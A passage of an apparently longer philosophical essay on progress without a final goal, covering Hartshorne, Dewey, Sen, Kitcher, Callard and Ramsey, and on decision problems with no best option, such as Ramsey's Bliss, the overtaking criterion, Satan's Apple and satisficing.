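Gregory and Leibniz both thought that creatures grow for ever because God is infinite. The American philosopher Charles Hartshorne held that God grows too. In *Man's Vision of God* (1941) and *The Divine Relativity* (1948), he defined a perfect being as one that no other being could surpass, but that can surpass itself.

Hartshorne's reason was that some kinds of value have no maximum. There is no greatest possible enjoyment of beauty, just as there is no greatest number, because something new could always add to it. If perfection meant having the maximum of every value, nothing could be perfect. Hartshorne did allow God an unchangeable perfection in other respects, such as always knowing everything there is to know. But he thought that the future is partly undecided, so there is more to know as time goes on. If there were 100 facts today and 110 tomorrow,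 God would know all of them each day. No other being could know more on either day, but God's knowledge would still have grown.

Aquinas and other classical theists would reply that a being that can still become better lacks something now, so it isn't yet perfect. Hartshorne answers that God lacks nothing he could have had today. This answer depends on Hartshorne's view that tomorrow's facts aren't yet there to know. If they were, a God who had to wait for them would lack something.

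The definition separates being the best agent from being in the best state. Hartshorne's God always ranks above everyone else but can always improve on his own condition, so being highest doesn't have to mean being finished. This doesn't give human agents a highest good of their own, since other people can surpass them in most things.

### The same path with value in different places

Kant and Fichte measure progress by a goal that lies ahead, while Gregory and Leibniz value the advance itself. People in both groups might live exactly the same life. The difference shows when we ask how well that life is going at a given step, as it does for an agent whose condition at step *n* has a value of 10 − 10/*n*:

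| Step *n* | Value | Distance from the goal of 10 | Gain at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

As an agent approaches such a goal, its distance from the goal shrinks towards zero, and so does the size of each gain. Someone who cares about the distance should therefore be more and more pleased, while someone who cares about the gains should be less and less pleased. If the value at step *n* is instead *n*, every gain is 1, so someone who cares about gains has no reason to become less pleased, but there is no goal from which to measure a distance.

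If the good is progress itself, an agent has it as soon as she starts to improve, so the objection that endless approach is not attainment no longer applies. Hegel's charge also loses much of its force, because she isn't waiting for something that always lies beyond her. Fichte can give nearly the same answer, since people fulfil the vocation he describes while they approach the goal. Kant has the least to say in reply, because he asks for holiness itself.

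But Kant's view works better for people who have stopped improving. Suppose a retired teacher is as kind and honest at eighty as she was at sixty. Measured by her distance from holiness, she has kept everything she gained. If her good consisted only in growing, she would have lost it twenty years ago, which is hard to believe.

Valuing only the advance can also make setbacks look attractive. A man who learns Greek, forgets it on purpose and learns it again has made twice as much upward progress as a man who learned it once and remembered it. Gregory would not count this as growth, because the man keeps sliding back like the climber on the sand. But that judgement requires Gregory to care how far people have got as well as whether they are advancing. Not every advance is worth making either, since a pickpocket can get better at stealing for ever. Gregory and Leibniz could say that progress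 is good because it is progress in goodness or in knowledge of God, whereas John Dewey later maintained that growth needs no end beyond further growth.

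## Can there be progress without a destination?

Dewey's view faces an obvious objection. If a person's growth is progress, her later condition must be better than her earlier one, and "better" can seem to make sense only by comparison with a best. Aquinas thought so, and wrote in the fourth of his five arguments for God's existence that people call things more or less good according to how close they come to what is most good, just as a thing is hotter the closer it comes to what is hottest.

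His example doesn't help him, because anyone can tell which of two cups of tea is hotter without knowing of a hottest thing. Some scales do have a maximum. No line can be straighter than one that doesn't bend at all. Linguists call the scale for "straight" closed and the scale for "tall", which has no maximum, open. Kant's holiness resembles straightness because it has a maximum, which is having no temptations. If goodness in general is more like height, one thing can be better than another even though nothing is best.

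### Ranking two options without an ideal

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist Amartya Sen criticized political philosophers such as John Rawls for trying to describe a perfectly just society. He called their theories "transcendental" because they are about arrangements that no others could surpass. In his view, people choosing between real policies do not need such an ideal, and having one would not settle their choice.

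*The Idea of Justice* uses mountains to show that we can compare two options without knowing the best possible one. A surveyor can find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley by measuring both, and knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain in the world makes no difference to her answer.

Sen argues that knowing the ideal would not be enough to choose between other options. Someone who believes that the *Mona Lisa* is the perfect picture still has to decide whether she prefers a Picasso or a Dalí. Closeness to the *Mona Lisa* is a poor guide to their value. Similarly, a person who likes red wine best and white wine second may dislike a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is.

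We can rank fractions by how close their squares are to 2, because fractions differ only in size. Societies differ in many ways. One may imprison the government's critics while another leaves more people in poverty. A perfect society would do neither, so we can't tell which fault is worse just from a description of it.

People may also disagree about the ideal. Sen describes three children who want the same flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. He thinks each child has a serious and impartial claim, so fair-minded people might never agree on who should get the flute. They would presumably still agree that giving it to any of the children is better than burning it. Similarly, people with different ideals of justice can agree that a society has become more just when it ends a famine or stops torturing prisoners.

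### When small improvements lead away from the best

Sen's critics mostly accept that an ideal is not enough. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) agrees with that part of his claim. The dispute is about whether people can do without one. The philosopher A. John Simmons objected in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that the higher of two small peaks may not be on the way to the highest. Suppose that a walker in thick fog can feel only whether the ground next to her is higher or lower, and that these are the heights along her path:

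| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

If she starts at place 3 and only steps uphill, she goes to place 2 and stops, because the ground is lower on both sides. She has gone up, but she is now further from place 6, the highest point. To get there, she would have had to go down to place 4 first. A city that widens its main road every few years may be in the same position. Each widening shortens journeys a little, but the new lanes take up the land it could have used for a railway.

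This is a good objection to comparing only the next steps, but it doesn't show that the walker needs to know which place is highest. If she knows that place 5 is higher than place 2, she has a reason to cross the dip, even if she has never heard of place 6. She needs to compare whole routes, and she can do this without an ideal.

She also takes a risk by crossing. Gerald Gaus argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that people know much less about societies very different from their own than about similar ones. A walker who goes down because of a rumour about a distant summit may find no summit there.

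### Fixed standards and final states

A reviewer for La Vie des idées made a different objection to the mountain analogy. Everyone agrees that mountains are compared by height, but in questions of justice, people must first decide what to measure, such as liberty or collective happiness.

The reviewer is right that comparisons need a standard, but a standard need not describe a final state. Mathematicians who search for ever larger primes have a fixed standard, since the larger of two primes is the better find. They have no final state to reach, because Euclid proved that there is no largest prime. A man who decides to visit every country has a standard that does specify a final state, and he may one day reach it.

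*Sen's Modest Justice* makes a related distinction between theories of ideal social arrangements and theories of values. A theory of values might specify how much poverty a society should accept to protect a certain liberty. We could use it to rank any two societies without describing the courts, schools and taxes of a perfect one.

An agent can make progress without a destination if it has a standard for judging whether one condition is better than another. It is harder to say where that standard comes from, and whether the agent can change it and still be making progress.

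### Dewey on growth

The American philosopher John Dewey wanted to do without a supreme end. In *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920), he argued that each situation has its own end. When a woman is ill, getting better is the supreme good for that situation, not a means to something higher. When she is out of work, earning a living is just as important. Her end is the improvement she needs now, rather than a state of health she reaches once and for all, and other situations will require other ends. Dewey concluded that "growth itself is the only moral 'end'".

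Dewey avoids the objection that growth for the sake of more growth is as empty as Aristotle's endless chain of means, because the woman also wants recovery for its own sake.

Dewey's view of good and bad people is less convincing. He said that a man is bad if he is getting worse, however good he has been, and good if he is getting better, however bad he has been. A father who now hits his children once a month instead of once a week would then be good, while a kind father who has become slightly less patient would be bad. Dewey hoped that judging people by their direction would make us strict with ourselves and humane towards others, which may be a reason to encourage the violent father but not to leave children with him.

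### The burglar

Some of Dewey's critics objected that a person can grow in a bad direction. In *Experience & Education* (1938), Dewey discusses their example of a man who practises burglary until he becomes an expert. The critics concluded that growth is not enough and that we must also say what people should grow towards.

Dewey replied that we should ask whether becoming a better burglar helps or hinders the man's growth in general. He thought growth in one direction was good only if it led to further growth, including in new directions. He left readers to decide whether the burglar's growth passes this test, but he clearly expected it to fail. Elsewhere in the book he describes learning that makes further learning harder: pupils whose drill in a skill leaves them in a rut, and a spoilt child who can't cope with anything that takes effort.

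This reply works for a burglar who learns only burglary. But another burglar might study electronics to defeat alarms, Dutch to work in Amsterdam, and acting to talk his way past porters. Each skill could lead him to others. A violinist who has practised for eight hours a day since childhood may have given up most of the other things she could have learnt. By Dewey's test, the second burglar seems to be doing better than she is.

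Dewey had already written in *Democracy and Education* (1916) that a gang of thieves has few interests in common and cuts itself off from other groups. This may be true of many thieves, but a sociable burglar with many interests could be an exception. A better reply is to count other people's growth too. At the end of his chapter on ethics in *Reconstruction in Philosophy*, Dewey says the supreme test of institutions is how much they contribute to the all-round growth of every member of society. A burglar who steals a carpenter's tools holds back the carpenter's growth.

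Even this explains only part of what is wrong with burglary. A burglar who takes a necklace that its owner has forgotten hardly affects her growth, but the necklace still isn't his. Dewey relies on more than growth when he defends democracy, a few pages before he discusses the burglar. He says we prefer democracy because it gives more people a better *quality* of experience. If quality just meant a tendency to produce more growth, the clever burglar would have plenty of it. If it means something else, growth is not the only standard.

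So the critics are right that growth needs a further standard, but it doesn't follow that growth needs a destination. A teacher can see that it would be bad for her pupil to get better at burglary, even if she has no idea what the perfect life for him would be.

### Kitcher on solving problems

The philosopher Philip Kitcher, who draws on Dewey, judges moral progress by reference to people's problems. He thinks of it as progress *from* a bad situation instead of *to* an ideal one. Medicine often advances this way. For example, doctors eradicated smallpox without first agreeing on what perfect health would be.

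Kitcher (2012) describes ethics as a series of what John Stuart Mill called "experiments of living", in which human societies have spent tens of thousands of years trying out ways to deal with the difficulties of living together. For example, people often ignore what others need, and rules against theft or in favour of sharing food can reduce the resulting conflict. Albersmeier (2022) explains in *The Concept of Moral Progress* that Kitcher treats morality as a set of rules that serve social order, so moral progress means that the rules do this better.

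On this account, however, a slave society whose rules keep the peace might seem to need no improvement. Kitcher deals with such cases in later work on the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love. He says that a society has a problem of exclusion when it ignores the complaints of the people it oppresses, so the slaves' suffering was a problem before anyone in power admitted it.

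This is a much better account of abolition, but it depends on a view about whose complaints matter. A slaveholder could also complain that abolition had taken away his labourers. To call abolition progress, we have to say that his loss is not the same kind of wrong as the one enslaved people suffered, and we can't learn that from social order alone. We can solve problems without a picture of the perfect society, as long as we have a way to recognise a problem.

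Kitcher uses long-term moral progress to explain how ethics can be objective. In *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) raise a different doubt, about whether progress of the kind he needs is likely. If they are right, people may solve moral problems and still fail to keep what they have gained. That would be a fact about history, and the idea of progress without a goal would still make sense.

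Progress in solving problems can also come to an end. Nobody can make further progress against smallpox while it stays eradicated. If a society had a limited number of problems and solved them all without causing others, it would reach a final state that nobody had planned. Kitcher's account allows for this but gives little reason to expect it, because new ways of living usually bring new problems.

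The philosopher Peter Singer's measure of moral progress has a clearer limit. Albersmeier reports that Singer sees moral progress mainly as recognising more beings as worthy of moral concern. Once people recognised every being worthy of that concern, they could make no more progress of this kind.

### Learning to value something new

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, distinguishes two ways in which people change themselves. Some changes serve something a person already cares about. Sick people, for example, want to be well when they see a doctor, so they can judge the treatment by whether it makes them well. Other changes affect what a person cares about.

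In self-cultivation, a person changes to serve a value she already has. Callard was a vegetarian when she visited her family in Hungary, and they kept cooking meat for her. She already valued being a good guest, so she decided to eat meat and to learn to enjoy it. That value stayed the same, and she could see in advance what she would gain.

Aspiration is trying to acquire a value one does not yet have. Callard began a doctorate in Classics with only a vague sense of what was good about it. She read thousands of pages of Greek and Latin, wrote prose in the style of Herodotus, and learnt Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She gradually came to feel grateful to the scribes who had copied the texts, and responsible for passing them on. She could not have weighed these rewards beforehand, because she needed the training to appreciate them. Her career as a classicist was short,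 but she still learnt to value something new.

It is hard to say what reason an aspirant has to begin. A review of Callard's book *Aspiration* in The Philosophical Quarterly gives the example of Gina, a student who doesn't much value classical music but has glimpsed its value and is considering a course in it. If she knew what the music had to offer, she would already value it. In the chapter *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that people like Gina act on a special kind of reason, which includes an awareness that they do not yet properly appreciate what they are pursuing. Another review, Thomason's *Aspiration*, quotes Callard's claim that people can act rationally on an idea of the good that they know to be inaccurate.

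*Eros, Interest, and Partiality* finds Callard's account "more baffling than enlightening". It objects that her aspirants respect what they are pursuing but have no real desire to pursue it. Gina might simply be curious, or might already like the music a little, and either ordinary desire would be enough for her to sign up without a new kind of reason. But her curiosity would be satisfied even if she found the music dull, so it can't show that she will be better off if she comes to love the music.

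In *The Retrieval of Ethics* (2009), Talbot Brewer describes "dialectical activities", which people can understand only by taking part in them. His examples include friendship, conversation, art and philosophy. A girl may first like a friend because they both play football. Later she finds that she can tell this friend the truth, and so begins to see what friendship can be. This helps her to be a better friend, which teaches her more about friendship. Brewer took the pattern partly from Gregory of Nyssa's account of the endless desire for God, but he thinks it is common in ordinary life.

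Brewer holds that people later see clearly the same good they first saw dimly, so the girl's standard becomes more accurate rather than being replaced. A critical review of *The Retrieval of Ethics* objects that Brewer makes it hard to see how anyone's desires could be fulfilled. A philosopher who loves philosophy may want to write a particular paper, and writing it fulfils that desire. The reviewer suggests that such papers are limited ways of realising an ideal. If so, she can finish a paper but not fully realise the ideal, just as the mason could finish his own wall but not the cathedral.

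### Progress and drift

Callard points out that people's values can also change for the worse, and says she assumes in her essay that the changes she describes are improvements. She explains how people can work towards a new value, but not how they could tell whether it is better than the old one.

Consider a potter who starts by making perfectly even bowls. After some years she comes to love the character of irregular bowls and makes those instead. Later she cares most about usefulness and makes plain bowls for everyday meals. These are the scores that each kind of bowl gets by each of her standards:

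| Standard | Even bowls | Irregular bowls | Everyday bowls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Character | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Usefulness | 4 | 5 | 8 |

Each time she changes her standard, her work gets better by the new standard and worse by the old one. When she turns to irregular bowls, her score for character rises from 3 to 9, but her score for evenness falls from 9 to 3. When she turns to everyday bowls, her score for usefulness rises from 5 to 8, but her score for character falls from 9 to 5.

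Improvement by the new standard can't be enough for progress. If the potter went back to caring about evenness and made even bowls again, her work would rise from 6 to 9 by that standard. After three improvements in a row, she would be making the same bowls as at the start. A man who joins a cult and comes to value obedience can also say that he has improved by his new standard.

Requiring a change to be an improvement by the *old* standard would be too strict. None of the potter's changes would count as progress, and neither would Callard's new love of Greek. People could make progress only by serving the values they started with.

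A step that is an improvement by every standard avoids both problems. Sen notes that when people rank options differently, the comparisons they all agree on still give a partial ranking, and that the different rankings may belong to one person who looks at a question in several ways. They could also belong to one person at different times. Suppose the potter learns to make bowls that score 7 for evenness, 6 for character and 9 for usefulness. They are better than her everyday bowls by all three standards, so she has made progress whichever standard is right. But none of the first three kinds of bowl is better than another by every standard, so we can't use this test to tell whether the earlier changes were progress.

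When a potter's taste changes, we have to ask why it changed to tell whether she has made progress. Charles Taylor argued in *Sources of the Self* (1989) that people can show one view to be better than another, without showing it to be absolutely right, if moving to it corrects a mistake or clears up a confusion. The potter may once have thought that all irregular bowls were careless. After years of handling them, she can tell a hollow made for the thumb from a place where the clay slipped. She still sees what is good about an even bowl, so she has gained an understanding without losing one. If she had changed only because irregular bowls were selling well, and had then grown used to them, her taste would have drifted, even if she came to hold it sincerely.

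Her return to even bowls could also be progress if her years of making the other kinds had taught her something about evenness, though someone who looked only at her shelves could not tell.

The cult member may claim that he too has corrected a mistake. Other people can check some of his claims, such as whether the group lets its members hear objections or whether its predictions come true. They can check some of the potter's claims by picking up the bowl. Such checks can expose many cases of drift, but they may not decide between two people who have both learnt a great deal and come to value different things.

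The potter may have wanted all along to make good bowls, whatever those turned out to be. Albersmeier suggests that people can have a similar moral aim, a desire for moral improvement "wherever it may lead". The potter can't work out what to make tomorrow from an aim this general, but it gives her a reason to reconsider her standard when she learns something new.

If there is a fact about which bowls are good, the potter has had a fixed standard from the beginning, although she did not know it and may never know all of it. Her changes of taste are progress if they bring her closer to that standard, and drift if they don't. If there is no such fact, she can still correct particular mistakes, but her corrections need not all lead in the same direction. Even if there were a fixed standard and she knew it completely, there might still be no best possible bowl.

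## Does an agent that maximises value always have a best option?

Suppose the potter decides that only usefulness matters in a bowl, and that another day's work always makes a bowl slightly more useful. She can rank any two bowls, but no bowl she could make is the best. Cases like hers are a problem for expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends. The theory tells people to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Two challenges to the theory are unlimited value and goods that people can't measure on a single scale, and either can leave an agent with no best option.

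### When there must be a best option

If an agent has a finite number of options and can rank them all, at least one of them is best. She can find it by comparing the first two options, keeping whichever is at least as good, comparing that with the next option, and so on. This works only if her rankings are transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea has no best option among the three, because he prefers another drink to whichever one he picks.

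An infinite set of options can lack a best one even if the agent can rank them all. A theorem usually named after the mathematician Karl Weierstrass gives conditions that guarantee a best option. Suppose a baker can set an oven to any temperature from 0 to 250 degrees, including both ends, and a tiny change in temperature makes only a tiny difference to the bread. Then at least one temperature is best, although there are infinitely many to choose from.

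More formally, if *X* is a set containing at least one option and *v* gives the value of each option, there is a best option whenever both of these conditions hold:

- *X* is compact, which means that from any endless sequence of options in *X* we can pick out an endless subsequence that closes in on an option in *X*. A set of numbers is compact if it lies between two fixed numbers and includes its own edges.
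- *v* is continuous, which means that if a sequence of options closes in on *x*, their values close in on *v*(*x*).

The proof starts with a sequence of options whose values converge to the least upper bound of all the values. Because *X* is compact, some of these options form a sequence that converges to an option *x* in *X*. Because *v* is continuous, their values converge to *v*(*x*). So *v*(*x*) equals the least upper bound, and no option is better than *x*.

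If either condition fails, the best option may disappear:

| Options | Value of option *x* | What is missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1 | *x* | Nothing | The best option is 1 |
| 0 ≤ *x* < 1 | *x* | The edge at 1 | Values approach 1 but never reach it |
| *x* ≥ 0 | *x* | An upper limit on the options | Values rise without limit |
| 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1 | *x* if *x* is below 1, but 0 if *x* is 1 | Continuity | Values approach 1, then drop to 0 |

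The agent in the last row is like a photographer who gets a better picture the closer she stands to the edge of a cliff, but falls if she reaches it.

A set can also have a best option without meeting these conditions. For example, if step *n* has value min(*n*, 10), the steps go on forever, but every step from the tenth onwards is a best option.

All this assumes that the agent can compare any two options, which the nurse with the viola could not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls a pair of options like hers incommensurable. A finite set that includes such pairs may have no best option, but it always has one that no other beats, provided that a series of better and better options never leads back to its start. An agent who keeps moving to a better option can then never return to one she has left, so she must eventually run out of better options.

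Picking any unbeaten option seems reasonable, but an agent who compares only two options at a time can still go wrong. Suppose the nurse accepts the job at the nearby hospital, then swaps it for the orchestra, since neither is better. She then swaps the orchestra for the distant hospital, since she can't rank those two either. Neither swap was for a worse job than the one she had, but she ends up with lower pay and longer shifts than at the nearby hospital. To avoid this, she has to consider the offers she has already given up.

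### One cake and no last day

An agent with unlimited time may have no best option where a mortal would have one. For example, a woman who will live for ever might have one cake that never goes stale. Eating an amount *c* of it in a day gives her √*c* units of value, so the first mouthful of the day is worth more than the last. If she spreads the cake equally over *N* days, eating 1/*N* of it each day, her total value is *N* × √(1/*N*) = √*N*.

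| Days | Slice per day | Value per day | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |

For any fixed number of days, equal slices are best, because moving cake from a bigger slice to a smaller one adds more value than it takes away. But she can always do better by adding another day. As she adds days, the total value rises without limit and each slice shrinks towards nothing. These plans approach the plan of never eating any cake, which has a value of 0.

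In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014), Paul Bartha, John Barker and Alan Hájek call this pattern "discontinuity at infinity", where a series of better and better choices approaches a choice that is much worse than the series suggests. They point out that an agent facing such choices may be open to a money pump, a set of trades that each look good but together leave the agent poorer, even though nothing is obviously wrong with its preferences. The woman might pay a penny for each extra day if the day was worth that to her. After the whole endless series, she would be left planning to eat nothing, and would gladly pay another penny to go back to eating the cake in one day.

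### Ramsey's Bliss

The woman would have a best plan if she cared less about later days. If each day counted for 10% less than the day before, her best plan would be to eat 19% of the remaining cake every day, for a total value of about 2.29.

Economists often discount the future in this way, but the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called it "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. He also showed that if people discount future enjoyment at a higher rate than the interest on their savings, their consumption falls towards bare subsistence.

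Ramsey wanted to know how much of its income a nation should save if it valued future enjoyment as much as present enjoyment. He assumed that the nation would last forever, that its population and capacity for enjoyment would stay the same, and that no war or earthquake would destroy its savings. He measured enjoyment as what people gain from consumption minus the burden of their work.

A nation with more capital, such as machines and buildings, can keep up a higher rate of enjoyment. Ramsey thought this rate must have a ceiling, which he called "Bliss", because economic causes alone could provide only a finite rate of enjoyment. A nation might reach Bliss because more capital would stop adding to people's income or leisure, or because people would already enjoy life as much as they possibly could. The rate might also rise for ever towards Bliss without reaching it, just as 10 − 10/*n* gets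 closer to 10 as *n* grows but never reaches it.

Many plans give infinite total enjoyment over an endless future, so comparing totals doesn't show which is better. Ramsey instead added up how far each plan falls short of Bliss. Suppose Bliss is 8 units a year. If people enjoy 5, 6 and 7 units in the first three years and 8 every year after that, the total shortfall is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. If they enjoy 4 and 7 units in the first two years and 8 every year after that, the total shortfall is 4 + 1 = 5, so the second plan is better.

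But the total shortfall can be infinite even if there is a ceiling. If people enjoy 10 − 10/*n* units in year *n*, the yearly shortfalls are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If people enjoy 10 − 10/2ⁿ units, the shortfalls are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, which add up to 10. Ramsey's method therefore works for a nation that never reaches Bliss only if the nation approaches it fast enough.

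His rule for saving is:

rate of saving × marginal utility of money = Bliss − present rate of enjoyment

The marginal utility of money is the extra enjoyment people get from spending one more pound. Ramsey credits John Maynard Keynes with a short argument for the rule. Suppose a nation ought to save £*z* this year. If it spends one pound more, it gains the marginal utility of that pound, but it takes an extra 1/*z* of a year to save the same amount. This delays its approach to Bliss, so it has 1/*z* of a year less at Bliss and 1/*z* of a year more at its present rate of enjoyment. Because £*z* is the right amount to save, the gain from spending the pound equals this loss, and multiplying both by *z* gives the rule.

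Ramsey illustrated the rule with a family that has an income of £500 a year. He supposed that spending £200 a year gives 3 units of enjoyment, and that Bliss is 8 units and requires spending £5,000 a year. At £200, spending one more pound adds about 1/60 of a unit. Saving the other £300 satisfies the rule, because 300 × 1/60 = 5, the gap between 3 and 8. So the family should save about £300, or 60% of its income. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

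In Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, people defer consumption and do extra work to reach a ceiling he calls Bliss. This sacrifice makes sense only if the ceiling stays within reach. Ramsey mentioned that inventions might raise the ceiling, and counted this as a reason to save more. But if inventions kept raising it without limit, there would be no fixed level from which to measure the shortfall.

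The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* suggests reading "enjoyment" more broadly as well-being. This reading makes Ramsey's aim more attractive but gives us less reason to believe in a ceiling. He may be right that wealth can add only so much to people's lives, but that doesn't show that the same is true of knowledge or friendship.

### Comparing plans by their running totals

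Other economists use the overtaking criterion to compare endless plans whose total value has no ceiling. *Constructing the Optimal Solutions to the Undiscounted Continuous-Time Infinite Horizon Optimization Problems* (Cai and Nitta, 2008) traces the criterion to 1965 work by Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi. It compares how much value each plan has produced by each point in time. Suppose one plan yields 3 on the first day and 1 on every later day, while another yields 1 every day. Both totals are infinite, but the first plan is always ahead by 2, so the criterion ranks it higher.

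If *u* and *v* are the sequences of rewards from two plans, *u* is at least as good as *v* by this criterion when

lim inf (as *T* → ∞) of (*u*₁ − *v*₁) + (*u*₂ − *v*₂) + … + (*u*_T − *v*_T) ≥ 0

The "lim inf" is the lowest level that the lead keeps returning to in the long run. A plan is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available plan by this measure.

Sometimes no plan is. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, gives an example in which an agent makes only one choice that matters. One option gives rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on for ever. The other gives a first reward of *c*, followed by 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. These are the running totals if *c* is 1:

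| Day | First option | Second option | First option's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | +1 |

The option that is ahead changes every day, so neither is at least as good as the other. The same happens whenever *c* is between 0 and 2, and no policy is optimal in those cases. Many studies of economic growth use a weaker test, which a policy passes as long as no other policy overtakes it. Both options pass this test.

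Jonsson discusses two ways to get an answer by averaging. The first compares the average reward per day, which is 1 for both options in the long run, so *c* makes no difference. The first option would count as optimal even if the second offered a million on the first day. Averaging the *lead* works better. The first option is ahead by 2 − *c* on odd days and behind by *c* on even days, so its lead averages 1 − *c*. It is therefore better if *c* is below 1 and worse if *c* is above 1.

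This second method, called average overtaking, always gives an optimal policy if there are finitely many situations and actions. Jonsson also shows that if a policy always takes the same action in the same situation, and is optimal by a ranking that meets five conditions, then it is also optimal by average overtaking. One condition is that a larger reward on any day is an improvement, and another is that swapping the rewards of two days makes no difference.

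Jonsson cites a proof that nobody can explicitly define a ranking that satisfies both of these conditions and compares every pair of endless sequences of 0s and 1s. An agent that cares about all days equally may therefore face incomparable options even if it values only one kind of thing.

The woman with the cake has no optimal plan even by the weaker test, because every plan is overtaken by another. If she eats nothing, any plan that includes a slice overtakes hers. If she eats some cake, her daily amounts can't all be equal, because one cake can't provide equal slices for ever. She can then pick two days with different amounts and eat the average of the two on both days instead. This raises her total value, and she stays ahead of her old plan for ever afterwards. Jonsson's result doesn't apply to her, because she can cut slices of infinitely many sizes.

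Cai and Nitta show when an endless problem can be solved by finding the best plan for each finite period and taking the limit of those plans. Roughly, the limiting plan must do almost as well over a long period as the best plan for that period. In their example, the shortest route from a point to a line is straight over any period, so the limit is straight too. The cake example fails this condition because the limiting plan yields nothing, while the best plan for *T* days yields √*T*.

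In an earlier paper, *Treating the Future Equally*, Cai and Nitta point out a further difficulty. Ordinary numbers can't express the requirement that nothing is left over at the end of an infinite period, so they use a larger number system that includes infinite and infinitely small numbers. In this system, the woman could divide her cake over an infinite number *H* of days, eating 1/*H* of it each day, and finish it. Rounding 1/*H* to the nearest ordinary number gives 0, which is why the cake seems to go uneaten. But the larger system doesn't give her a best plan either, since taking *H* + 1 days would be better.

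### Wine and apples

The philosopher John Pollock invented a simpler case of choice without a best option in 1983. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes his description of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving for ever. Someone who expected to die could open the bottle towards the end of her life, but an immortal who waited for the best moment would never drink it, and would have done better to drink it on the first day.

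Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a man in purgatory. God offers him two days in heaven if he first spends a day in hell, and he accepts because he thinks it is a good bargain. At the end of that day, God offers to add two more days in heaven if he spends another day in hell. God repeats this offer every day and the man always accepts, so he stays in hell for ever. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he would accept.

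They designed another puzzle, Satan's Apple, to show that an agent can get into trouble without making this mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as she can. Satan tells her to think about each piece separately. If she takes finitely many other pieces, one more won't get her expelled, and if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her anyway, so she may as well have the extra piece. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and God expels her.

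Suppose Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. Satan is right that taking piece 1 is better than leaving it, whatever else she takes, but it doesn't follow that she should take every piece. That inference works when there are finitely many options. If a man has a finite number of outfits, and his green trousers go better than any others with everything he owns, then his best outfit includes the green trousers. But Eve has no best selection, because any finite selection is worse than the same selection with one more piece, and any infinite selection is worse than none.

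If Eve decides about the pieces one at a time, the outcome depends on whether she can bind herself to stop. If she can bind herself to stop after the first million pieces, she will eat plenty of apple and stay in the garden. Planning to stop isn't enough, because after the millionth piece she would still do better to take one more. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve can't bind herself, and is certain that taking one piece has no effect on her later choices, she is rationally required to take every piece. In their view, God would be punishing her for being unable to bind herself, not for being irrational.

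Even if Eve firmly resolves to refuse every piece, she may still take infinitely many. Suppose each time there is a one in ten million chance that she will take the piece anyway, independently of what she does with the others. Over infinitely many pieces, the probability that she takes infinitely many is 1.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues against excusing a decision rule on the grounds that it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. He argues that this excuse would have surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory. One can fairly ask why a rule should count as right for Eve if it requires her to do what she most wants to avoid. But any rule that required her to stop would have to require her to refuse some piece that would do her no harm. The dispute is about whether we should judge rules by single choices or by whole series.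 Neither side needs to say that Eve's desires contradict each other.

Arntzenius and colleagues also consider what to do when there is no best option and no deadline. Suppose God lets a woman choose any finite lifespan. If the value of *n* years is 10 − 10/*n*, she can sensibly ask for a very large number. With 1,000 years she would get 9.99, and no other choice could give her more than 0.01 extra. But if *n* years are worth *n*, the value has no upper limit for her to get close to. All we can say is that asking for more years is always better than asking for fewer, which doesn't settle how many she should ask for.

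### Choosing something good enough

One way to stop is to satisfice, which means choosing an option that is good enough instead of the best. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s, mainly to describe how people choose when they lack the time or information to find the best option. A woman looking for a flat may take the first one that is dry, affordable and near her work. If the likely improvement isn't worth the extra searching, she is doing the best she can with limited time.

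In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), the philosopher Michael Slote defended the bolder view that a person can rationally turn down a better option even when it requires no extra sacrifice. Someone who isn't hungry might decline a snack he would enjoy because he is fine as he is. In an earlier paper, Slote discussed fairy tales in which a hero with a single wish asks only for his family to be comfortably off, which seems modest rather than irrational.

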